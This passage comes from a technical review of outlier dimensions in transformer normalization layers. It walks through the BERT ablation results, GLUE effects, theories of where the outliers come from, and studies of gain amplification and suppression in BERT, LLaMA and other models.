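| mBERT | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 6.92 (3) | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 (2) | 2.00 |

Zeroing random dimensions barely changes the loss, but zeroing one outlier dimension raises BERT-base's loss from 2.30 to 3.33, and zeroing two raises it to 4.53. RoBERTa's loss rises most, from 1.99 to 5.23 with one outlier zeroed and 7.85 with two. The paper's text says that zeroing 24 parameters raises RoBERTa's loss almost fourfold, but the table shows this increase for 48 parameters. With 24, the loss is 2.6 times the original. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so RoBERTa's rises from about 7 to 187 and then to more than 2,500.

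The damage tends to grow with model size, but the intervention also changes more layers in larger models, from 4 in BERT-small to 24 in BERT-large. We therefore can't tell from the table whether larger models rely more on these coordinates.

Kovaleva and colleagues gave RoBERTa a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with six tokens masked. The unchanged model restored four of them and gave plausible alternatives for the other two, such as 1986 for the release year 1984. With both outliers zeroed, it described the film's blend of "comedy, dinner, and horror". It also garbled words that weren't masked, changing "Ghostbusters" to "lock". With two random dimensions zeroed instead, it still filled every blank sensibly.

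Puccetti and colleagues found that, across 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, zeroing the outlier coordinates made BERT-base predict common tokens more often and rare tokens less often. BERT's attention heads often focus on punctuation and on the special markers at the start and end of a passage, but in an example from layer 10, this focus vanished when the outliers were zeroed. BERT therefore seems to use these coordinates both to tell rare words from common ones and to direct its attention.

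### Damage to downstream tasks

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested BERT-base on GLUE, a standard set of English sentence-understanding tasks. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on each task and then zeroed the outliers. In a separate experiment, they zeroed the outliers before fine-tuning. The last four columns give changes in points.

| Task | Unchanged score | 308 zeroed after fine-tuning | 381 zeroed after | Both zeroed after | Both zeroed before |
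|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 |
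| RTE (inference) | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −0.7 |

After fine-tuning, zeroing a random pair of dimensions changed no score by more than about a point. Zeroing the outlier dimension 308 hurt similarity judgments a lot and grammaticality little, while zeroing the other outlier, 381, did the reverse. On sentiment, zeroing either outlier alone had little effect, but zeroing both lowered the score by 20.8 points.

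Drops on different tasks are hard to compare. CoLA's score is a correlation coefficient, not a percentage of correct answers. *GLUE* (2018), which introduced the benchmark, explains that the coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and that uninformed guessing scores 0. RTE is a two-way choice, so a fall of only 10 points, from 61.7 to 51.7, leaves the model close to guessing.

These results come from a single starting point for fine-tuning. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task, and the main effect remained. With both dimensions zeroed, MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5 to 58.4, with a standard deviation of 3.3 across runs, and CoLA fell from 56.9 to 15.9. The exact drops are less reliable on some tasks. MRPC fell by 29 points on average instead of 8.6, with a standard deviation of 16.3. In RoBERTa, most of the harm comes from one dimension. Zeroing dimension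 588 lowered MNLI accuracy from 87.6 to 59.4, while zeroing dimension 77 lowered it only to 85.5. Zeroing both lowered it to 44.9.

When the zeroing came before fine-tuning, BERT-base recovered almost completely, losing an average of about 1.5 points across tasks, counting both versions of the MNLI test. On a small task, fine-tuning was too short to restore the zeroed parameters, so the other weights must have done nearly all of the compensating. Kovaleva and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, and Adam moves a parameter by roughly that much per step. STS-B has about 6,000 training examples, which makes fewer than 400 steps over four passes in batches of 64. A zeroed gain could therefore have reached only about 0.02, while a typical gain in BERT-base is around 0.8.

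So the tasks don't require these coordinates, but a model trained with them comes to depend on them. The recovery is weaker evidence about how much of BERT's pretrained knowledge remains, because even a randomly initialized BERT can learn GLUE tasks fairly well. Kovaleva and colleagues expected the model to recover for this reason.

### Most of the outlier gains are small

The paper describes the outliers as high-magnitude normalization parameters, which suggests large gains amplifying a few coordinates. Its appendix gives the actual values for BERT-base:

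| Layer | Mean gain | Gain of 308 | Gain of 381 | Bias of 308 | Bias of 381 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.343 | 0.404 | −1.325 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.400 | 0.374 | −0.678 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.851 | 0.408 | 0.549 | −0.070 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.562 | 0.388 | 0.075 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.615 | 0.360 | 0.200 | −0.083 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.692 | 0.411 | 0.403 | −0.394 |
| 7 | 0.834 | 0.752 | 0.375 | 0.785 | −0.337 |
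| 8 | 0.810 | 1.163 | 0.335 | 0.959 | 0.304 |
| 9 | 0.831 | 1.618 | 0.262 | 0.129 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 1.437 | 0.254 | −0.415 | 0.258 |
| 11 | 0.817 | 1.671 | 0.185 | −0.667 | 1.234 |
| 12 | 0.633 | 0.273 | 0.536 | 0.225 | −0.021 |

Of the 24 gains for dimensions 308 and 381 across the twelve layers, 20 are below their layer's mean. Dimension 381 has a small gain in every layer, and in layers 4 to 9 it has the smallest of all 768. Dimension 308 has the largest gain in layers 8 to 11 but a below-average gain in the other eight layers. The description "high-magnitude" fits the biases much better. Biases in BERT-base average about −0.03, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.10, and in eight of the twelve layers either 308 or 381 has the largest bias in absolute value.

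Layer 11 contains both kinds of outlier. Dimension 381 has a gain of 0.185, less than a quarter of the mean, and the layer's largest bias, 1.234. As its normalized value goes from −1 to 1, its output rises only from 1.05 to 1.42, so the norm suppresses most of the variation between tokens and adds a constant. Dimension 308 has a gain of 1.671 and a bias of −0.667, so the norm amplifies variation there, and the output rises from −2.34 to 1.00 over the same range.

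The gains and biases do not fully account for the large activations either. Kovaleva and colleagues plotted the activations for a random passage and saw high values at dimension 381 in layers 7 to 10. But in layer 7, that dimension has a gain of 0.375 and a bias of −0.337, which would turn normalized values of −1 and 1 into −0.71 and 0.04. An output of magnitude 2 would require a normalized value of magnitude at least 4.4. So if the dimension stands out after this norm, it must already have stood out before it, and the gain made it smaller.

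### Magnitude or position

Kovaleva and colleagues also checked whether zeroing any extreme LayerNorm parameters would do as much harm as zeroing the outliers. They ranked all the output LayerNorm gains in BERT-base by size, took the 12 or 24 largest, and zeroed each one together with the bias at the same position. They then did the same starting from the largest biases. Unlike the outliers, the parameters chosen this way could be at different positions in different layers.

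| Parameters zeroed | Loss with 24 zeroed | Loss with 48 zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Random pairs | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest gains and their biases | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases and their gains | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Dimension 381 | 2.44 | |
| Dimension 308 | 3.32 | |
| Dimensions 308 and 381 | | 4.53 |

Zeroing 48 parameters in the two outlier dimensions raises the loss by 2.23, about twice as much as zeroing 48 of the largest biases. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that both the magnitude of the parameters and their consistent position matter. The evidence for this is much weaker when only 24 parameters are zeroed, because zeroing the largest biases then does almost as much harm as zeroing dimension 308 and far more than zeroing dimension 381.

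The groups being compared also probably overlap, which weakens the comparison. Dimensions 308 and 381 hold the largest bias in most layers, so a list of the model's largest biases likely includes many of theirs. A list of the largest gains probably includes dimension 308 in layers 8 to 11, where its gains are around 1.2 to 1.7, but it would not include dimension 381, whose gains are all small. A better control would have excluded both dimensions from the lists.

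Position may still explain why earlier researchers missed the effect. Many of them had pruned BERT, setting large numbers of its weights to zero, and it still performed well. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *BERT Busters*, Rogers points out that nothing in the usual pruning methods would make them remove the same position in every layer.

### The effect by layer

Zeroing both outliers in a single layer of BERT-base raises the loss only slightly, from 2.30 to 2.33 for the first layer and to 2.40 for the last. After the first layer, later norms can restore the coordinates with their own gains and biases.

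Kovaleva and colleagues then extended the zeroing backwards from the last layer. The loss was 2.67 for layers 11 and 12, 2.81 for layers 9 to 12, 2.87 for layers 7 to 12, and 4.53 for all twelve layers. Zeroing the last six layers therefore caused only about a quarter of the total increase in loss. Because nobody zeroed layers 1 to 6 alone, we can't tell whether the early layers are more important or whether the model can tolerate the zeroing as long as some layers still pass on the coordinates.

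Puccetti and colleagues partly answer this by zeroing one dimension in one layer at a time. Zeroing dimension 381 did the most harm in layers 4 to 6, and zeroing only layers 7 to 12 leaves those layers intact. Zeroing dimension 308 had a larger effect on the language-modelling loss in the final layers. The two dimensions seem to have different roles at different depths, which fits their different effects on the GLUE tasks.

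### When the outliers emerge

To see when in training the outliers appear, Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium with 8 layers and 512 dimensions from scratch on a collection of books, saving a copy every 2,000 steps. After about 50,000 steps, the gains and biases began to move away from their starting values, and the loss began to fall at about the same time. By the end, dimension 417 was the only one more than three standard deviations from the mean in both gain and bias, whereas the published BERT-medium has two such dimensions.

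Kovaleva and colleagues leave open whether there is a causal link between the outliers and the model's improvement. Puccetti and colleagues add that both changes coincided with the end of warm-up, the initial phase of training in which the learning rate gradually rises. The end of warm-up could have caused both.

Puccetti and colleagues also studied checkpoints of a BERT-base model trained for 2 million steps. Its outliers were dimensions 218 and 674 throughout. Zeroing 218 clearly hurt MNLI accuracy from about step 80,000, while zeroing 674 alone did not at that stage. The damage grew until roughly a million steps and then fluctuated, while accuracy after zeroing slowly improved. A model's dependence on its outliers can therefore develop long after the outliers appear.

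There is some dispute about where the large values come from. Luo and colleagues trace them to positional embeddings, the vectors that BERT-style models add to the input to mark each token's position. In RoBERTa, coordinates 77 and 588 already stand out in these embeddings. Luo and colleagues also trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, and the one without positional embeddings had no outliers. But that model couldn't tell the order of the words, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. It may lack outliers because it learned so little.

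Rogers thinks the norm that follows the embeddings is the more likely source of the outliers. In BERT-base, that norm's largest weight is at position 308, where the embeddings have ordinary values. Rogers suggests that this weight produces a large value that carries through to later layers. The original paper contains evidence against this, since zeroing selected embedding weights along with the weights of the norm after them did not remove the distortion in later layers. An early norm may contribute to the outliers, but later layers can evidently produce them without it.

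### Other architectures

Kovaleva and colleagues found similar effects in four models outside the BERT family. This time they zeroed each dimension in turn, rather than selecting dimensions by their parameters, and then zeroed the most damaging ones together. The results therefore show that a few dimensions matter far more than the rest, but not that those dimensions have unusual gains or biases.

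| Model | Task | Dimensions zeroed | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA (generator) | Masked words | 2 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| XLNet | Words in shuffled order | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| BART | News summaries | 2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 large | Next word | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

BART has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the summary, and only the encoder's norms were changed. Puccetti and colleagues later found a milder effect in a vision transformer, where zeroing two dimensions reduced accuracy on a 100-category image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, which they attribute to those models' very small vocabularies.

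GPT-2 needed a different intervention because it is a pre-norm model, in which the last operation of each layer is the MLP's output matrix. In every layer, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the weights and bias that produce the chosen coordinate of that matrix's output. This changes about 185,000 parameters (0.024% of the model), compared with 48 in BERT-base. Zeroing one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but zeroing six at once multiplied the perplexity by more than 300.

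Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 withstands the loss of a single dimension because it is so much larger. Another possible reason is that the intervention is less complete, since the embeddings and attention layers can still write to the coordinate. The experiment left every gain in GPT-2 unchanged, so a model's heavy dependence on a few coordinates of its residual stream can be shown without changing its normalization parameters.

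## Whether the BERT damage comes from the gains or from the coordinates

These ablations could have come out the same way even if every gain in BERT were equal to 1, so they don't establish that the gains and biases made dimensions 308 and 381 special. *BERT Busters* draws roughly that conclusion, attributing the phenomenon to large scaling factors and biases that interact in the same dimension throughout the model.

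Because BERT is a post-norm model, zeroing a coordinate's gain and bias deletes that coordinate from both the next attention layer's input and the skip path (the route that carries the old vector around a sublayer). Even if all gains were 1, and the MLPs had learned to write something important into coordinate 308, zeroing its gain and bias would delete that information and the loss would jump. So the experiment measures how much the rest of the model relies on a coordinate, but it doesn't show whether the gain made that coordinate important.

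### Tests that would separate the two

A better test would reset the gain to its layer's mean instead of zero, which removes the unusual gain but keeps the coordinate. In layer 11 of BERT-base, this would cut the gain of dimension 308 by about half and more than quadruple that of dimension 381. If the loss barely changed, the unusual gains would matter little, even if the coordinates themselves are important.

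One could also zero the gain and the bias separately. Zeroing only the gain leaves the constant $b_i$ on every token, while zeroing only the bias removes that constant and keeps the variation between tokens. If later layers use dimension 381 in layer 11 as a constant, zeroing its large bias should cause most of the damage.

Both tests start from a trained model, though, so they still measure what the model relies on. To find out whether gains cause outliers to form, someone has to train the same model with and without gains and compare the activations.

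Nobody seems to have published any of these tests on a BERT-style model. Kovaleva and colleagues always zeroed the gain and bias together. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) separates them, but only in fine-tuning, where adjusting just the biases worked better than adjusting just the gains in both BERT-base and BERT-large. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) comes closer to the retraining test. Dropping the gains and biases from LayerNorm did not hurt performance on six of eight datasets, but that comparison covers performance and overfitting, not outliers.

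In an appendix to *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) come closest to intervening on the gains alone. They trained OPT-125m, a small pre-norm model, with weight decay on its gains, which the default setup exempts. Weight decay steadily pulls parameters toward zero. Decaying the gains reduced the largest activation from about 340 to 88 and barely changed perplexity. But average kurtosis rose from 1,777 to 2,080, with a lot of variation between the two training runs. Kurtosis does not depend on overall scale, so a simple explanation is that smaller gains shrank the activations overall and left a few coordinates as dominant as before.

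*Outlier Suppression* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also gives direct evidence that gains can amplify outliers in BERT. In a BERT model fine-tuned on sentiment, both the gain and the norm's output stood out at dimension 308. In the paper's example, the outputs reach about −60, while the biases lie between 0 and 3. No normalized value in a 768-dimensional model can exceed $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7, in magnitude, so the gain must have been above 2. That is larger than any of dimension 308's gains in the output LayerNorms, so the example presumably comes from a norm after attention.

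Dividing out the gain weakened the outliers but did not eliminate them, so the gain was amplifying values that were already unusual. Wei and colleagues then move the gains into the skip path and the next layer's weights. This leaves the model's function unchanged, so it can't show what caused the outliers.

### Deletion also rescales everything else

Zeroing a large coordinate also scales up the others, regardless of the information it holds. The next norm divides the whole vector by its root mean square, which the large coordinate had increased.

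Take a vector with 768 coordinates, 767 of size 1 and one of size 20, with signs that make the mean roughly zero. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{767 + 20^2}{768}} \approx 1.23$$

so normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.81. Once we delete the large one, the root mean square is almost exactly 1 and they stay at 1. All 767 have grown by about 23%. In general, deleting a coordinate that is $a$ times as large as the others multiplies the rest by $\sqrt{1 + a^2/(d-1)}$. For $a = 5$ the increase is under 2%, but for $a = 60$ the others more than double.

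In BERT, the next norm feeds the MLP. Unless attention wrote something back into the deleted coordinate, the MLP's inputs would be about a quarter larger than in training. The increase doesn't compound with depth, because every norm resets the overall size, but zeroing the coordinate in every layer repeats the disturbance each time.

This weakens the random controls in *BERT Busters*. Deleting a coordinate of ordinary size changes the others by less than 0.1%, so the controls show that deleting a random coordinate is harmless, but not that the outliers' content matters. A better control would replace the outlier with its average over tokens, which removes the information but roughly preserves the vector's length. Another would delete the coordinate but still divide by the original root mean square. The rescaling could matter a lot, since Qiu and colleagues argue that it is the main function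 of outliers in recent pre-norm models.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues also suggests that losing the coordinates' content does not fully explain the damage. They zeroed outlier coordinates in vectors taken from BERT and RoBERTa, without passing the altered vectors through any further layers. They used the similarity between two vectors to judge whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. The best accuracy rose slightly, from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. Simple sentiment classifiers trained on the altered BERT vectors scored only half a point lower, whereas zeroing both outliers inside a fine-tuned BERT lowered the score on the same dataset by about 20 points.

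The comparison is loose, because the classifiers could adapt to the missing coordinate and the BERT outlier was coordinate 557 rather than 308 or 381. Still, even without the outliers, the vectors seem to contain most of the information these tasks need. If so, the harm arises mostly in the later layers, because they use the outliers for something else, because the norms rescale the other coordinates, or both.

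### Position embeddings

Luo and colleagues trace the outliers to the position embeddings, but their own observations suggest that the gains and biases also contribute substantially. In BERT-base, coordinate 557 is extreme in the embedding of the first position but ordinary in the other position embeddings and in the token embeddings. After the first norm, however, it is extreme on every token.

A norm processes each token separately, so it can't spread a value from the first token to the others. Attention could, but Luo and colleagues attribute the spread to the gains and biases, which all tokens share. In the norm after attention, coordinate 557 has one of the six largest gains in each of the first ten layers. They conclude that LayerNorm is the reason the positional pattern spreads through the model.

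Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict a token's position from its vector, and measured each coordinate's contribution as the absolute value of its weight times its activation. The outliers in RoBERTa contributed most. But the probe had no bias term, and a coordinate with a large, nearly constant value can substitute for one. Such a coordinate could score highly without containing information about position.

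The RoBERTa trained without position embeddings had no outliers, but it was too poor a model to settle whether position embeddings cause them. Kovaleva and colleagues found evidence against the position account. The distortion in later layers remained after they zeroed selected embedding weights, so a trained BERT does not need those weights to produce its outliers. The weights could still have started the outliers early in training, with later layers learning to produce them independently. Ablating embeddings or gains after training can't show whether they started the outliers.

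### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues think the origin lies in the training data, where a few tokens are extremely common. In BERT-base, the size of a token's value at dimensions 308 and 381 correlates with the token's frequency in that data, much more strongly than at random coordinates. For dimension 381, the correlation is highest in the middle layers, where zeroing the dimension also does the most harm. For dimension 308, it is high in the early layers and fades later.

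To test for causation, they trained three BERT-medium models from the same initial weights but on differently prepared text. The table gives MNLI accuracy before and after zeroing each model's most damaging outlier.

| Training text | Unchanged | Outlier zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Separator after every sentence, frequent tokens often replaced by random rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

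Flattening the token frequencies reduced the damage from 12.7 points to 2.4. But making the separator about ten times rarer increased the damage to 31.8 points, which a simple frequency account does not predict. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one that mattered. They also acknowledge that training on scrambled text produced a worse model, which may partly explain why that model depended less on its outliers.

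This experiment also measures the damage from zeroing, so it tests what makes a model rely on outliers, not what makes their activations or gains large. It does show that the data affect which coordinates stand out. All three models had the same starting point, but dimension 378 was the most damaging outlier in the first two, while the third had its outliers at 353 and 362.

Outliers also relate to token frequency in newer models that predict the next word, but removing them has the opposite effect. BERT predicts common tokens more often without its outliers. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed the last-layer outliers of Pythia-12b, the model predicted common tokens less often, and the number of distinct tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. They suggest that the type of model and the different selection criteria may explain the discrepancy. Frequency probably matters in both cases,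 but the outliers can't have quite the same function.

### Attention heads that need to do nothing

The best-tested alternative comes from quantization research. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) found that storing BERT-base's activations in 8 bits lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 42.7%. Keeping just the sum of the MLP's input and output at full precision brought it back to 82.6%. In layer 11, the MLP's output contained extreme values in a few coordinates, while its input had a far narrower range.

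That is strong evidence that the gains are not the immediate source of these values. The MLP takes its input directly from the norm after attention, so that norm had already applied its gains, but the output LayerNorm had not. The MLP's own weights produced most of the increase.

As for why an MLP would learn to do this, Bondarenko and colleagues noticed that in one layer 11 attention head, most tokens attended to the separator, and that a few coordinates determined this. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head can't ignore every token. But it can still output almost nothing by putting nearly all the weight on a token that contributes very little, such as the separator.

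Their 2023 paper, *Quantizable Transformers*, develops this into a full explanation. To put nearly all the weight on the separator, its score must be much higher than those of the other tokens. Normalization limits the size of the vectors that attention reads, so the preceding MLP has to write a very large value to leave a big enough difference. Because softmax never outputs an exact zero, training can keep pushing the values up.

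Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by retraining BERT-base with a slightly different softmax. The best version replaces each attention weight $p$ with

$$\text{clip}(1.025\,p - 0.025,\ 0,\ 1)$$

which turns any weight below about 2.4% into an exact zero. The largest activation fell from 735 to 21.5 and average kurtosis from 3,076 to 80, while perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.39. Adding a learned gate that can switch off a head's output reduced the maximum to 39.2. As a control, they tried a version that could produce exact ones but not exact zeros, and the maximum stayed above 700.

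These models kept their ordinary LayerNorm gains and biases, so separate gains for each coordinate are not enough to produce the most extreme values. But a kurtosis of 80 is still far above the Gaussian value of 3, so something still favors a few coordinates, and the experiment doesn't rule out the gains as the cause.

The account also fits some outliers better than others. In layers 10 and 11 of a fine-tuned BERT-base, over 97% of the extreme values were on separators, full stops and commas. They occurred in seven dimensions, mostly 180 and 720, but also others including 308 and 381. This looks more like massive activations than like coordinates that are large on nearly every token. It also matches Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention and no massive activations but still has an outlier dimension.

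Outliers can also sometimes be reduced without changing attention. In a small vision transformer, Bondarenko and colleagues noticed outliers right after the patch embedding layer. Adding a LayerNorm there, while keeping the usual softmax, reduced the maximum from 359 to 81 and kurtosis from about 1,018 to 24.5.

### Which accounts leave room for the gains

Token frequency and the need to do nothing mainly explain why a large coordinate is useful. The gains could still help produce one. If a head needs a big difference in scores, training could widen it with a larger gain in the norm just before attention, a larger value from the MLP, or both. The large gains of dimension 308 in layers 8 to 11 would fit this, since those norms' outputs feed directly into the next layer's attention. Dimension 381 does not fit, because its gains are small and its large bias in layer 11 adds the same constant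 to every token, which doesn't help distinguish the separator.

The position account is also compatible with the gains playing a role, and Luo and colleagues' version depends on them. In that version, the embeddings supply an unusual value at one position, and LayerNorm's parameters extend it to the other positions.

The MLP outputs in layer 11 and the retraining with a modified softmax are evidence against the stronger claim that the gains are the original source of BERT's extreme values on separators and punctuation. There is much less evidence from BERT about whether the gains are the source of coordinates that are large on most tokens. None of these experiments tested whether outliers still appear when BERT is trained without per-dimension gains, so it remains open whether the gains are necessary.

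## How trained gains amplify some coordinates and suppress others

Researchers can read the gains of a trained model to see how they scale an outlier coordinate, whatever first made it large. Some found large gains on these coordinates, and others found gains close to zero. The studies used different models and recorded activations at different points, some before the norm and some after it.

### Amplification in BERT

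In the fine-tuned BERT model that Wei and colleagues examined, the gain at dimension 308 enlarged values that were already unusual. To measure the overall effect of the gains, they quantized the outputs of the 12 norms that follow attention to 6 bits, once with the gains and once with the gains divided out. They computed the cosine similarity between the quantized and original vectors, which is 100% when both point in the same direction.

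The cosine similarity between the original and quantized vectors was between 93.3% and 98.6% with the gains, depending on the layer, and between 98.7% and 99.4% without them. In the seventh layer, the angle between the vectors was about 21 degrees with the gains and 8 degrees without. The difference was largest in the middle layers and small in the last one. BERT is a post-norm model, so the LayerNorm outputs, including the values amplified by the gains, are the residual stream itself.

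Gains don't have this effect everywhere. In three fine-tuned RoBERTa models, the norms after attention scored at least 97.0% even with their gains, and quantization did the most damage inside the MLPs. In BERT-base's other set of norms, which follow the MLPs, most gains at the outlier dimensions are unusually small. Dividing out a small gain can create an outlier, because the division also applies to the bias. In layer 11, dimension 381 has a gain of 0.185 and a bias of 1.234, so the division would turn the bias into a constant of 6.7.

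### Amplification in LLaMA models

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, examined the norms in LLaMA models, which are pre-norm. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its mean across tokens was more than four standard deviations above the average of all values and its standard deviation across tokens was below 1/3. In the first layer of LLaMA-13B, the number of outliers rose sharply between the norm's input and its output. It also rose sharply when they used thresholds of two and six standard deviations instead of four.

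With the massive activations removed, a recount of outliers after each step showed that multiplying by the gains added outliers and normalization did not.

A rising count doesn't by itself show that the gains favor particular coordinates. The limit of 1/3 is absolute, so a coordinate can fall below it just because all the coordinates shrink. If every gain were 0.5, all standard deviations would halve and more coordinates could fall below the limit, even though the norm would scale them all equally.

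A second experiment is more convincing. Raman and colleagues replaced the gains at the outlier coordinates with the average gain of the same norm, which noticeably reduced the number of outliers. Setting those gains to zero had a similar effect, but that deletes the coordinates. The averaging test has not yet been done on BERT.

They also measured how such a change affects predictions. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, they replaced every gain more than a certain number of standard deviations from the mean with the mean, and compared this with replacing the same number of randomly chosen gains. The unchanged model's perplexity was 7.83.

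| Gains replaced with the average | Beyond 6 standard deviations | Beyond 4 | Beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying gains | 8.35 | 11.42 | 61.95 |
| As many random gains | 7.83 | 7.91 | 8.04 |

The model clearly depends on its unusual gains, but the random control is weak. A randomly chosen gain is usually close to the average, so replacing it with the average changes almost nothing. The table also doesn't separate unusually large gains from unusually small ones. Raising a tiny gain to the average could harm the model a lot if that gain had been scaling down a very large coordinate.

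Because LLaMA is pre-norm, these amplified values exist only in the copy of the residual stream that each sublayer reads, not in the stream itself. They matter for quantization because the sublayer multiplies that copy by its weight matrices. They show only one thing about the stream, which is that later layers read some of its coordinates more strongly than others.

Massive activations in the residual stream come from a source other than the norm gains. In the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-3B, the largest value the norm passed to the MLP was 4.19, while the largest value in the MLP's output was 328. Most of the increase occurred inside the MLP, after the gains had acted.

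### Suppression of the largest coordinates

Qiu and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern when they started from the stream. Their baseline was a 24.6-billion-parameter pre-norm model with gated attention and a stream of 2,048 coordinates. Gated attention suppresses massive activations, but dimension 304 was still larger than the others on nearly all tokens. Most gains stayed close to 1, but the gain at dimension 304 differed from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004.

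A gain of 0.004 nearly removes dimension 304, the largest coordinate in the stream, from the sublayer's input. No normalized value can exceed $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45, so after the gain is applied this dimension can contribute at most 0.18.

The image model DINOv3 shows a similar pattern at its last norm. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found in *DINOv3* that some dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter version have values that stay large across image patches and across images, and that grow with depth. The final LayerNorm learned to scale these dimensions down strongly. Its parameters may not suit features from earlier layers, so anyone using those features may need another way to handle the outliers. In tests of matching points between images, applying the final norm made some models perform badly, so Siméoni and colleagues tried each model with and without it.

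### How a suppressed coordinate can rescale the others

Qiu and colleagues argue that a large coordinate serves to shrink all the others through the normalizer, the same effect that complicates the BERT ablations. The small gain then keeps the large coordinate itself out of the sublayer. They call this outlier-driven rescaling.

Suppose that the outlier makes up a fraction $r$ of the stream vector's length. If its gain is $\epsilon$ and no other gain is larger than 1, their proof gives

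$$\text{RMS}(\text{output}) \le \sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

This limit falls as $r$ grows if $\epsilon$ is below 1, but stays at 1 for any $r$ if $\epsilon = 1$. The ordinary coordinates still shrink when $\epsilon = 1$, but the outlier's growth makes up for the lost length.

The table shows the effect for a vector with 2,048 coordinates, where all but one have size 1 and gain 1.

| Size of the outlier in the stream | Others after the norm | Outlier after the normalizer | Outlier after a gain of 0.004 |
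|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 25.0 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 36.1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 41.2 | 0.16 |

An earlier layer can write 60 instead of 30 into one coordinate for a particular token, which can reduce the rest of the sublayer's input by more than a quarter. A gain can't make this change for only some tokens, because it is the same for every token.

The outlier can be useful even if it has the same value on every token. Normally, the normalizer erases all information about a vector's length, since doubling the vector also doubles its root mean square. But if the outlier stays at 60 while the other coordinates double from 1 to 2, their values after the norm rise from 0.60 to 0.83. A large constant in the stream therefore preserves information about the size of the other coordinates, which the sublayer can use.

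The gradient through a pre-norm, given earlier, suggests how training could produce such a coordinate. One term is proportional to the coordinate's own gain, so it nearly disappears when the gain is close to zero. The other term is the coordinate's normalized value times a factor shared by all coordinates. If shrinking the norm's whole output would lower the loss, this second term makes gradient descent increase the suppressed coordinate in proportion to its size, so a coordinate that is already large grows fastest. Adam weakens that proportionality by rescaling each parameter's update. Qiu and colleagues report the gains of trained models but not how they developed, so we don't know whether the small gain or the large activation came first.

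### Tests of the rescaling account

If the outlier's purpose is to change the root mean square, a model should no longer need it in the stream once it has another way to do that. Qiu and colleagues tested this by adding a learned vector $p$ before the normalizer:

$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{p_i\,x_i}{\text{RMS}(p \odot x)}$$

A large $p_i$ makes coordinate $i$ count for more in the root mean square, and a small $g_i$ can then scale the coordinate back down. In dimension 1326 of the trained model, $p$ reached 7.19 while the ordinary gain $g$ was 0.06. That coordinate counted about 52 times as much in the mean square as it would have with $p_i = 1$, but its net multiplier was only 0.43. No coordinate of the stream was persistently large anymore, and the highest activation fell from 1,960 to 988.

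They also tried a gate after the norm. A small network reads the norm's output and multiplies each coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1, so the model can shrink a sublayer's input directly. With this gate, the outlier dimension largely disappeared and the gain farthest from 1 was 0.73. (The paper calls 0.73 a deviation from 1, but compares it with 0.004 and 0.06, which are gains.)

Another possible explanation for this result is that the gate took over the suppression that the gains used to do, since it treats coordinates separately and tends to give large values smaller factors. A simpler gate that multiplies the whole vector by a single number can rescale a token's vector but can't suppress individual coordinates. It reduced the outlier dimensions about as much, although the model performed only about as well as the baseline. This favors the view that the outliers served to rescale token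 vectors.

Qiu and colleagues compared more variants in 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. All the models below have gated attention.

| Variant | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RMSNorm | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Learned vector before the normalizer | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gate after the norm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Stream clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 32 | 2.041 |
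| Dynamic Tanh with a gate | 53 | 1.969 |

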